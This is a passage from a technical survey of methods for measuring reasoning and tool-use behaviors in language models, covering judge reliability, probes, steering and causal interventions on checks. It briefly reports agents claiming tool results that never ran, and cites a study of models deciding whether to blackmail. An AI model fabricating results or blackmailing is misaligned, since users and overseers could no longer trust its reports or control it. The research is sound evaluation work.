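| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.64 | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.71 | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The main judge's labels showed a drop by half, while the annotators' labels showed a large increase. The second judge, from a different model family, gave labels that showed a change close to the annotators', although its kappa was only slightly higher than the main judge's.

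Both judges gave the same rate at step 1,900, so the reversal comes from their different rates for the base model. At most 1.3 of the 26.0 percentage points that the main judge reported for the base model can be real revisions, so its false-positive rate there was at least 25%. At step 1,900, its false-positive rate was at most about 15%. This drop in false positives during training hid a rise in real revisions.

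The audit is small, and weighting can give a few sentences a large influence on the estimates. The 95% interval for the annotators' figure at step 1,900 runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The annotators also chose labels together instead of working independently, so how often they would have disagreed is unknown. Even so, the result shows that a kappa of 0.64, similar to that of several labels in *BIASTRACE*, does not guarantee that a measured trend is in the right direction.

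### Making labels comparable across checkpoints

One safeguard is to hide from the judge which checkpoint a trace comes from, and to label all checkpoints together in random order with the same version of the judge. This keeps an expectation of improvement from biasing the labels toward the later model. Hiding telltale words can help too. Kou and colleagues removed opening words such as "wait" from sentences before showing them to their main judge, so that the labels would depend on the rest of the sentence. The judge's labels still reversed the trend, because the base model's sentences differed from the later ones in other ways.

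Human validation should therefore include responses from both early and late in training, with enough examples to estimate the error rates separately for each. This takes more labels than most studies collect. In the example with a measured rate of 26%, suppose people labeled only 50 late-training responses that contained no check, and the judge had wrongly flagged 10 of them. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 9% to 31%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. With 1,000 such responses and the same proportion wrongly flagged, the corrected rate would be between about 6% and 14%, provided the sensitivity were known exactly.

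Some labels will fail validation even with a carefully written prompt. Ramineni and colleagues dropped two labels, "unresolved" and "missing logic", which had a kappa below 0.3. Kou and colleagues removed all their judge-based revision trends from the main findings, under a rule they had set before the audit. Setting the rule in advance matters because researchers who have already seen the curves may be tempted to keep the judge that gives the more interesting one.

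## Detecting behaviors from model activations

Keyword searches and judges work on the text a model writes, so they can miss a check that leaves no sign there. Some researchers therefore examine activations, the numbers a model computes while predicting the next token. Each layer of a language model produces a vector *h* for every token, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers look for a direction along which *h* changes when a behavior occurs, which they can then use to score every token in a trace.

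### Three ways to find a direction

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations.

1. A judge, a keyword list or a tool log marks the positions where the behavior begins. Other positions serve as negative examples.
2. The researchers run the traces through the model and save *h* at each of these positions.
3. They fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is close to 1 where the behavior begins and close to 0 elsewhere. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
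4. They test the probe on traces that they left out of the fitting.

Studies often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even if the AUROC is high, most of the probe's alarms can be false when the behavior is rare.

The difference-of-means method needs labels too, but no fitting. It subtracts the average activation at *n*₀ positions without the behavior from the average at *n*₁ positions with it:

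*v* = (1/*n*₁) Σ*h*ᵢ − (1/*n*₀) Σ*h*ⱼ

A new position's score is the projection of its activation *h* onto this direction, (*h*·*v*)/|*v*|. Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) just before a check and (2, 2) elsewhere. Then *v* is the difference, (3, 0), and a new activation of (4, 7) has a projection of 4. The two averages have projections of 5 and 2, and 4 is closer to 5, so the method predicts a check.

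A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a long list:

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) and *ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and *ĥ* is the reconstructed activation. Each entry of *z* measures how strongly one direction, a column of *W*₂, is present. Training minimizes ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀, the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ for each nonzero entry of *z*.

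Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained an autoencoder with 2,048 directions on a small reasoning model's activations from its answers to 500 math problems, using one activation per reasoning step. The directions come without names, so to find the ones for reflection, the researchers had GPT-5 label each step as reflection, backtracking or other, then found the most active directions in each group. The names therefore still depend on a judge's labels. The autoencoder separated reflection and backtracking from other steps better than it separated them from each other.

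The paper also proves that an autoencoder of this kind recovers the true behavior directions if activations are sums of a few such directions plus noise, but that condition is the hypothesis that needs testing.

### Steering as a test of cause

A direction that predicts a behavior may be correlated with it without causing it. To test for a causal effect, researchers steer the model by changing its activations as it writes. If the direction affects the behavior, adding a multiple of *v* should make the behavior more common, and subtracting it should make it rarer. Researchers can also remove the direction by setting the activations' projection onto *v* to zero. In the two-number example, adding *v* turns (4, 7) into (7, 7), and removing the direction gives (0, 7).

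In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered four behaviors, including backtracking and expressions of uncertainty, in three small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. GPT-4o labeled the behaviors in answers to 500 tasks. The researchers then computed a direction for each behavior as a difference of mean activations, using the labeled passages and the token just before each one. On 50 new tasks, adding the direction for backtracking or uncertainty made that behavior more common, and subtracting the direction made the behavior less common.

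Zhang and colleagues got similar results with their reflection direction. In the example they print, the model gave the same correct answer whether it was steered toward more reflection, toward less, or not at all.

Steering experiments need baselines because a large change to a model's activations in any direction can disrupt its behavior. Ward and colleagues compared their backtracking direction with random noise, the average activation, and directions for other kinds of reasoning steps. The backtracking direction had a clearly larger effect, but random noise also made the model write "wait" more often.

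The same direction was a poor detector of backtracking because it was present in much of the text and sometimes absent where backtracking began. Successful steering shows that a direction can trigger a behavior, but a detector must also avoid false positives. Ward and colleagues suspect that several directions together trigger backtracking.

### Representations that predate the behavior

Comparing activations from before and after training can help show whether a behavior is new. Ward and colleagues ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on traces from a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. They computed a backtracking direction from the base model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach. Adding this direction to the fine-tuned model's activations made it backtrack about as effectively as adding a direction computed from its own activations. The two directions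 had a cosine similarity of 0.74, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero.

However, neither direction made the base model backtrack. The representation existed before fine-tuning but apparently did not yet cause backtracking. The experiment measured backtracking by counting only "wait" and "hmm", so it would have missed any that was phrased differently.

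*From Emergence to Control* reports that the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in only 0.6% of its answers to competition problems. When the researchers had it continue reasoning from a fine-tuned version of the model, cut off just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. They also compared activations just before a reflection with activations at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, where no reflection followed. In a two-dimensional plot, the two groups formed separate clusters in both the pretrained and fine-tuned models.

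The rise to 18.6% shows that the pretrained model can reflect in a suitable context, but it may be imitating the style of the text. Stopping the same traces at points where the fine-tuned model did not reflect would help test this. The clusters are weaker evidence, because an activation just before "wait" has to carry information about the next word. These researchers could steer their pretrained model toward reflection, while Ward and colleagues could not. The two studies used different model families, and Gandhi and colleagues had already found more backtracking and verification in a base Qwen model than in a base Llama model.

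The fine-tuned models in both studies learned from another model's traces, so neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

Information in a base model's activations may come straight from the prompt, and its presence does not show that the model used it. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over a few example requests for each tool, then assigned each new request to the tool with the most similar average. This method identified the right tool even in Gemma and Llama base models that were bad at writing the call. But a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector, did about as well from the request alone. Any system that represents the topic of a question about rain in Tokyo can match it to the weather tool.

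### Reading the decision to call a tool

A tool log already records every call, so reading calls from activations is useful mainly if it reveals what caused a call, whether the model needed it, or whether the call was wrong.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied what makes a model call a tool. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which Qwen3-8B began a tool call for one verb and answered in text for the other. Using 300 pairs, they averaged the model's activations at the last prompt token for each type of request, then subtracted the "discuss" mean from the "write" mean to get a direction. On 200 other pairs, adding this direction to the activations for "discuss" requests always produced a call, and subtracting it from those for "write" requests always prevented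 one.

The researchers then tried the direction in other settings and compared it with random vectors of the same length.

| Setting | Change | Decisions flipped by the direction | Decisions flipped by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, database and email requests | Added or subtracted, after rescaling | 100% | 0% |
| Multi-turn tasks, where the model would call a tool | Subtracted | 36.7% | 1.5% |
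| Multi-turn tasks, where it would answer in text | Added | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests with no action verb | Subtracted at 1.5 times the strength | 100% | 16.2% |

This is good evidence that the direction affects calls beyond the original prompts, although it controls them less reliably in long tasks. The study also found that the model's general tendency to call tools comes from the prompt. Given only the call-format template and a request, the model almost always began a call, whichever verb the request used.

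*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) steered five models with a direction based on each model's own probability of starting a tool call. In Qwen3-4B, the call rate rose from 7% to 82%. With live web search, accuracy on questions about obscure topics rose from 29% to 56%. The model made about 1.1 searches per question at that accuracy, so the gain shows that searching helped, but not that the direction picks out questions that need a search. The paper also reports that the added calls were mostly for questions about less popular topics, which is better evidence of selectivity.

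### Needing a tool

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool. They had six models answer tasks without tools and labeled a task as needing a tool if the model got it wrong. A probe trained on activations at the end of the prompt from 900 tasks reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 when tested on 2,250 tasks.

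The probe was also compared with two simpler signals on Qwen3-4B. Each signal determined whether the model's response would begin with a sentence proposing a direct answer or one proposing a tool call. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with the model's answer when asked whether it could manage without tools, and 85.6% with the model's probability of starting a call.

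The probe may partly detect how hard a task looks, as the researchers acknowledge. The tasks range from the capital of France to facts about invented entities, and from small sums to arithmetic in the trillions. A second probe, trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, gave 82.2% accuracy at 0.469 calls per task, compared with 84.8% at 0.456 for the original. Without retraining, the original probe reached an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.80 on six existing sets of factual questions.

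*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared when models needed a tool with when they called one. It counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Across four models, the decision whether to call a tool disagreed with this label on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions.

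The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the end of the question, where the model produces its next token. In most disagreements, the need probe was right but the model did something else. The paper concludes that models often recognize the need for a tool without acting on it. But the researchers had trained the probe to predict need, so it could be right even if the model never used the same information.

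They then used the need probe to force or block tool calls on test problems. The table compares the results for two models with those of a rule that never calls a tool. That rule's error rate is the share of problems that needed a tool, calculated here from the full datasets.

| Model and task | Disagreement before | With the probe | Never calling a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
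| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The largest improvement, for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, could mostly be achieved without a probe, because the model rarely needed the calculator. The Llama result on arithmetic is much stronger evidence that the probe detects something useful, but it may be detecting how difficult a problem is. Cheng and colleagues found the need for a tool easier to predict in arithmetic than in factual questions, and suggest that this is because long expressions look hard.

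### Detecting wrong calls

A tool call with a plausible but wrong argument may run without an error, in which case the log will not show the mistake. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models and trained probes to detect incorrect calls from the activation at the last token of each call. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and many also scored above 0.75 on kinds of error missing from their training data.

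Each model had only 225 test examples. The analysis excluded models that made mistakes on 20% or more of the calls, so each remaining test set contained at most about 45 wrong calls. The study did not steer the models, and it describes its findings as correlational.

There is little evidence from activations about emergent tool behaviors. *Structured but Silent* (2026) notes that activation studies of tool use have mainly examined the decision whether to call a tool and the detection of failures. The tool studies described here do not look for the use of code to check work or for recovery after a failed call. They also test only finished models, so they cannot show when any of these directions formed or whether reinforcement learning produced them.

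### What else a probe can detect

A probe inherits the errors in its labels, whether the labels come from a judge, as in the study by Venhoff and colleagues, or from a keyword search. *From Emergence to Control* used the keyword "wait", so the direction it found may represent that word better than reflection in general.

Even with correct labels, a probe may detect only the next word. Ward and colleagues guarded against this by taking activations from well before the backtracking began. They also found that their direction did not directly raise the scores of "wait" and "but" as next words.

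Wu and colleagues ran a stricter test. In eight models, steering switched the call to a chosen tool in 56–78% of tool pairs, while random vectors switched at most three of 210 pairs. They then built a second direction that only raised the score of the tool's name. At the last layer, it worked at least as well as the original steering direction. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the original direction switched more calls than the second, and most of its effect remained after they removed the part that raised the name's score. These middle-layer results are evidence that the models represent the tool choice as more than the next word.

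Training can also change what a fixed probe measures. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning changes the size of activations. In the two-number example, a researcher might flag every position with a projection above 3.5, halfway between the two averages. If training made all activations 50% larger, a position at 2.5 would move to 3.75 and be flagged, even though the behavior had not become more common.

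The direction that represents a behavior in a model's activations can rotate during training. If the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, a probe built on the old one registers only 74% of a change along the new one. Some directions are more stable. Wu and colleagues found that average activations for each tool, taken from a base model, kept most of their accuracy at middle layers of the instruction-tuned version. Refitting the probe at every checkpoint allows for rotation, but then the readings at different checkpoints come from different probes. It is safer to run every checkpoint on the same labeled traces and report the probe's error rates for each one.

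### Predicting what would change a behavior

An explanation of a behavior should help people predict when it will occur. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) tested whether activation tools help people make such predictions. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described the range of a random-number function incorrectly in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30.

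They collected many such edits, some of which changed a behavior by at least 50 percentage points and some by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which group each edit belonged to from the original transcript. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder with a description of each direction, and the other two were models trained to describe activations or answer questions about them.

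None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, including when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' output usually contained references to both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The tool that describes activations produced such a statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

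The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests in which researchers trained a model to hide a particular behavior. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering because a predictor that can intervene could come close to running the experiment itself. Their result therefore counts against using descriptions of activations to explain a model's behavior, but leaves open how well a validated probe can detect one specific behavior.

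## Testing whether a verification step changes the answer

Suppose a model has an answer, writes "let me verify with code", gets a matching result, and repeats the answer. The model may have relied on the check, or it might have given the same answer whatever the code returned. The trace looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to change the check and see whether the answer changes.

### Five interventions

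The invented rollout about multiples of 3 and 5 contains such a check. A program returns 401 in turn 2, a second calculation gives the same result in turn 3, and the model answers 401 in turn 4. A researcher could intervene in five ways.

1. **Delete the step.** Remove turn 3 with its output and have the model answer from what is left.
2. **Resample it.** Go back to the end of turn 2, sample many new continuations, and compare their answers with those of continuations sampled from the end of turn 3.
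3. **Corrupt it.** Change a number in the model's own text, for example 200 to 203, so that the check comes to 404.
4. **Replace the tool output.** Keep the model's code but return a wrong value, such as 399.
5. **Stop before and after.** Make the model answer at once at the end of turn 2, and again at the end of turn 3.

Deleting the check tests whether the model can reach the same answer without it. Resampling compares the check with whatever the model would otherwise have written, which may be another check. Corrupting the check's text or output tests whether the model uses its content.

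*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for whether written reasoning matches how a model reaches its answer, describes several such tests. It counts a step as causally important if changing the step changes the final answer. But a sampled answer can also change by chance, so comparing answer probabilities is better.

### The effect as a difference in probabilities

Let *h* be the trace up to the check and *v* the check with its output. The effect of the check is

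Δ = *P*(correct | *h*, with *v*) − *P*(correct | *h*, without *v*).

Suppose a researcher samples 100 continuations of the invented rollout with the check and 100 in which the model has to answer without one. If 97 of the first group and 98 of the second are correct, the check looks useless, because its estimated effect on accuracy is −1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +3.

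In another rollout, the model has the same checking habit, but the program in turn 2 returns the wrong answer, 467, so there is an error to find. With a check, 60 of 100 continuations are right, compared with 5 of 100 without one, an effect of +55 points.

If a share *w* of first answers is wrong, the average effect of the habit in this example is 55*w* − (1 − *w*) points. The effect is 4.6 points when 10% of first answers are wrong, but only 0.1 when 2% are. At 2%, a random sample of 50 traces has a 36% chance of containing no wrong first answers. A study of ordinary traces may therefore show no effect from a check that would repair more than half of the model's errors, so the effect on wrong first answers has to be measured separately.

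### How often reflection changes a first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a model first states an answer. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models solving math problems without tools. Another language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human readers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they checked. The researchers treated the text between two candidates as a reflection.

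Over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. But this is a percentage of all reflections, including those that followed a right answer and had nothing to correct. If 80% of reflections followed a right answer, a rate of 2% would mean the model corrected one wrong answer in ten. Reflections used 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

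Kang and colleagues also stopped one of the models, Qwen3-8B, at its first candidate answer. This cut token use by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The 3.8-point loss equals a fifth of the stopped model's errors, so reflection can be mostly repetition and still repair a substantial share of errors. Some of the loss may come from the small model that triggered the stop, which could misclassify an intermediate result as an answer.

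The paper also compares two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first attempt.

That is a fair account of where the accuracy came from, but the models may also have become better at correcting themselves. Better first answers leave fewer errors to correct, so if first-answer accuracy rose from 70% to 77.7% and the gain from reflection rose from 3 to 3.1 points, the net share of errors repaired would rise from 10% to 14%.

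### Resampling from every step

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find the sentences that matter most in a trace. They chose ten math problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong trace for each. For every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that replaced it and everything after it. They kept the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed from the one with the original sentence in place.

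Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that calculated. Forcing an answer after each sentence instead made calculations appear most important. One trace shows why the methods disagree. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, then decides to recheck, and in sentence 13 starts converting the number to decimal. The conversion leads it to the right answer, which is 19 because the first digit needs only three bits.

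Expected accuracy, measured by resampling, jumps at sentence 13. The jump does not appear when the model is forced to answer right away, because it has only begun the conversion and cannot yet give the result. Stopping a rollout right after "let me verify with code", before the code has run, would underestimate the effect of a check for the same reason.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares the measured importance of steps with how important they look. It defines a step's importance as its advantage, which is the change the step makes in the probability that the model reaches its original final answer, and estimates this from 50 continuations per step. In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps begin by suspecting an error. The first proposes to check the problem setup and does not change the probability. The second finds a wrong sign in the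 position of a point and raises the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Such steps are rare. In traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its long reasoning mode turned off, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 points with high confidence. Du and colleagues asked judges to find these steps from the text. Because the labels came from a limited number of samples, even a perfect judge could not match them exactly, so the researchers estimated the best achievable score. The best judge scored one-ninth of that. Models fine-tuned for the task reached about half the achievable score on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10–20% on those that ended in a right one. A step's importance is therefore only partly visible in the text, and least visible in traces that end in a right answer. In those traces, a judge that correctly labels a passage "verification" may still be unable to tell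 whether the verification mattered.

A step can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Computing one part of the expression may be essential, but if the model does it in every continuation, resampling shows no change. The same is true of a check that the model always makes. To measure the check's value, researchers have to compare continuations that contain it with continuations that don't. If the model never skips the check, they may have to force it to.

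### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of corrupting single steps. They added random offsets between −3 and 3 to the numbers in a step, or deleted the step if it had no numbers. They then stopped the model right after the step and recorded the probability the model assigned to *y*\*, its answer after its complete reasoning.

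They made this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = ½(|*p*₁ − *p*₁′| + |*p*₀ − *p*₀′|)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of *y*\* with the earlier steps intact and altered, and the prime marks the corrupted version of the step being tested. Suppose these values for the check in the invented rollout:

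| Earlier steps | Original check | Corrupted check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score is (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255. From the first row alone, a researcher would conclude that the model ignores the check, but the second row shows that the model can use the check when the earlier work is wrong. Because the score includes this comparison, it works much better for redundant checks than simply deleting the check.

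Zhao and colleagues call steps with little causal effect "decorative" and report the share that score 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were checks. In one trace, a model finds that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches, and then recalculates it "more accurately" with the same result. Every step of the recalculation scored below 0.005.

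A low score could also mean that the model can solve the problem from the question alone. In that case, all four probabilities will be close to 1 and every step will score about zero. This could plausibly happen with large models on MATH. Reporting the model's accuracy with no written reasoning would make the scores easier to interpret.

The paper also examines cases where the model gave the wrong answer even though a correct check followed the altered steps. Steering the model's activations during the check recovered the right answer in up to 51% of these cases. So models can fail to use a correct check, but the experiment selected for such failures and therefore does not measure how common they are. Steering in a random direction would be a useful comparison, because random directions repaired between 21% and 77% of wrong answers in another of the paper's tests, where the model had followed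 a corrupted step.

### Edits unlike the model's own text

An edited trace may contain text that the model would never have written, and the model may then respond differently than it usually would. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Some were handwritten or came from other traces. For others, they resampled the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

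The handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the decision little, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect even on the text next to them, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. The main results concern decisions rather than verification steps, but they are a good reason to doubt a null result from a single handwritten edit.

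Deletion has a related problem, because the model may write the deleted content again later. If a researcher deletes "let me verify with code" and the model verifies three sentences later, the rollout still contains a check, so comparing it with the original would underestimate the effect of checking. Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's resilience, the number of times they have to remove its content before the model stops writing it again.

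A model's response can also depend on how the researcher edits the trace. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edited intermediate results and found that models reacted differently when the edit corrected an error than when it introduced one. Their reactions also depended on whether the original input gave them another way to reach the answer. In a second experiment, the model had to pass the intermediate result to a tool, and the paper checked whether the tool call's argument changed with the edit. This shows whether the edited value reached the call, which the final answer may not reveal.

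### The influence of a stated answer

The format of a solution can also produce a large effect in a corruption test. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models written solutions to grade-school math problems and corrupted different parts of them. When the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", corrupting the final third lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. With that line removed and all the reasoning kept, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the original drop came from the answer line rather than the reasoning near it.

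Garcia then combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63–100% of cases, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) in 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B in about 1%. The problem is therefore most serious for the small models common in training studies. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) also found that performance depended more on whether the final answer was visible than on the reasoning steps.

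These models were reading finished solutions. When they wrote their own reasoning, probes found that they settled early on an answer in fewer than 5% of cases. So the result is a warning about corruption tests and does not show that the models' own reasoning is useless. Garcia recommends three controls: measuring accuracy from the question alone, recording where the answer appears in the text, and corrupting every part of the solution in turn.

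In the invented rollout, the output of the check is the last number before the final answer. If a researcher changes that number to 399 and the model answers 399, the model may be copying the latest number. If the researcher deletes the check and the model still answers 401, the model may be copying the output of turn 2. Neither result shows that the model compared the output of the check with the output of turn 2.

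### Wrong values from tools

In a tool-use trace, researchers can change a tool's output without editing the model's own words. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave models 300 arithmetic problems and a broken calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. Models often accepted such values when no error message came with them, and a short warning in the prompt improved detection, according to a review of this work in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026). In that paper's own experiments, which also introduced faults into tools, silent failures were the hardest for models to handle.

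A model can only reject a false value if it has a reason to doubt it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines when that reason becomes available. In one of its airline tasks, a tool reports that it has changed a reservation, but the record is unchanged. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again, but it may do so only after telling the customer that the change succeeded.

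In 44 of 1,191 runs with such faults, the agent relied on the false information and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. Only the 17 clearly show an agent relying on a false value despite having seen evidence against it. In the invented rollout, a false 399 in turn 3 would test for this, because the model has already seen 401.

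In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed the tool's input instead of its output. The software replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, for example Manchester instead of London, so the tool returned a real result for the wrong request. Each altered run had a matching unaltered run with the same model and task.

| Pairs of runs | Errors without the change | Errors with it | Difference |
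|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 pairs, 7 models | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 points |
| 376 pairs in which every altered-run call was valid | 26.3% | 71.0% | +44.7 points |

Agents solved 516 tasks in the unchanged run and failed 286 of them after the change. In 157 of those failures, the agent made the required calls but never repeated the altered call with the right argument. The larger difference in the second row is a less reliable causal estimate, because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened after the change. But it makes sense that a wrong argument does more harm when the call runs.

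The scoring method affected the result as much as the intervention did. Gurram used a program that compared the executed calls and the answer with the correct tool output. When three language models judged the same pairs, the estimated effect was only 2.5 points, because their reference texts described the task without giving the right values. Gurram withdrew several claims that earlier versions of the paper had based on such judges. An intervention can therefore appear harmless if the judge cannot recognize a wrong answer.

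### Results reported without a tool call

Agents sometimes report checks they never ran. Gurram also counted traces in which the agent reported a tool result although no tool had run. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. These rates are probably underestimates, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge found.

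Much of this came from the harness, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same output and then accepted the answer without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model traces with no executed call. With a standard function-calling interface, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 93.5% of traces, up from 61%. The rates therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

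A model that makes up tool results can also appear resistant to errors. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of the 175 runs meant to be altered, so there was usually no call to alter. Its error rate was about 95% with or without the intervention. Before testing whether a check affects the answer, researchers should confirm in the execution log that the check ran.

### Starting from a wrong answer

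A good test varies both the earlier answer and the result of the check. The table shows what three hypothetical models would do on the problem about multiples of 3 and 5. One ignores checks, one copies the latest result, and one investigates whenever two results differ. We assume the investigation succeeds.

| Earlier answer | Result of the check | Ignores the check | Copies the latest result | Investigates |
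|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401 (right) | 401 (right) | Right | Right | Right |
| 467 (wrong) | 401 (right) | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 401 (right) | 399 (wrong) | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 467 (wrong) | 467 (wrong) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

An ordinary confirming check belongs in the first row, where all three models give the same answer. The second row separates the model that ignores checks from the other two, and the third separates the model that copies the check's result from the one that investigates. Copying can be a good policy, since a working interpreter is usually more reliable than a model's mental arithmetic, but it doesn't protect against a faulty check. In the last row, the check repeats the original mistake, which could easily happen if the model runs the same flawed program twice.

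Researchers can create the second row by changing a right answer to 467, or they can wait for rollouts in which the model makes the mistake itself. Inserted errors are quick to produce, but they may be too easy to repair, because the model usually has the right approach and only has to redo one step. A model's own error may come from a wrong approach that also affects its check. Natural errors therefore give a more realistic estimate, but they take more rollouts to collect. If 2% of first answers are wrong, finding 50 errors takes about 2,500 rollouts, before any resampling.

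## Comparing accuracy with and without tools during training

Papers on tool-use reinforcement learning often plot accuracy and call rate side by side. Both can rise even if the tools don't help, because training also makes models better at answering without them. In one run by Hu and colleagues, an image-reading model's call rate rose from 68% to 75% and its accuracy from 59.3% to 67.7%. When they tested the same two checkpoints without tools, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 67.7%. Tool use therefore accounts for less than half a point of the gain of more than eight points.

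The comparison requires measuring every checkpoint's accuracy twice on the same questions. For tool-available accuracy, *A*(*t*), the prompt describes the tool, and the model may call it or answer directly. For tool-free accuracy, *F*(*t*), the tool is unavailable and the prompt does not describe it.

### The MED framework

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (ICML 2026) builds a framework called MED on measurements of accuracy with and without tools during training. Its stages are Measure, Explain and Diagnose.

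The Measure stage tracks the gap *G*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) − *F*(*t*) over training. The change in tool-available accuracy then splits exactly into a tool-free part and a tool-induced part:

*A*(*t*) − *A*(0) = [*F*(*t*) − *F*(0)] + [*G*(*t*) − *G*(0)]

Suppose a starting model scores 45% without tools and 42% with them, and a later checkpoint scores 60% without tools and 64% with them. Accuracy with tools rises by 22 points, of which 15 are tool-free gain and 7 are tool-induced. Three of those 7 points only offset the accuracy the starting model lost by using tools.

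To summarize a whole run, the researchers add up the size of each part over training, ignoring its sign:

*U* = ∫ |*F*(*t*) − *F*(0)| d*t*

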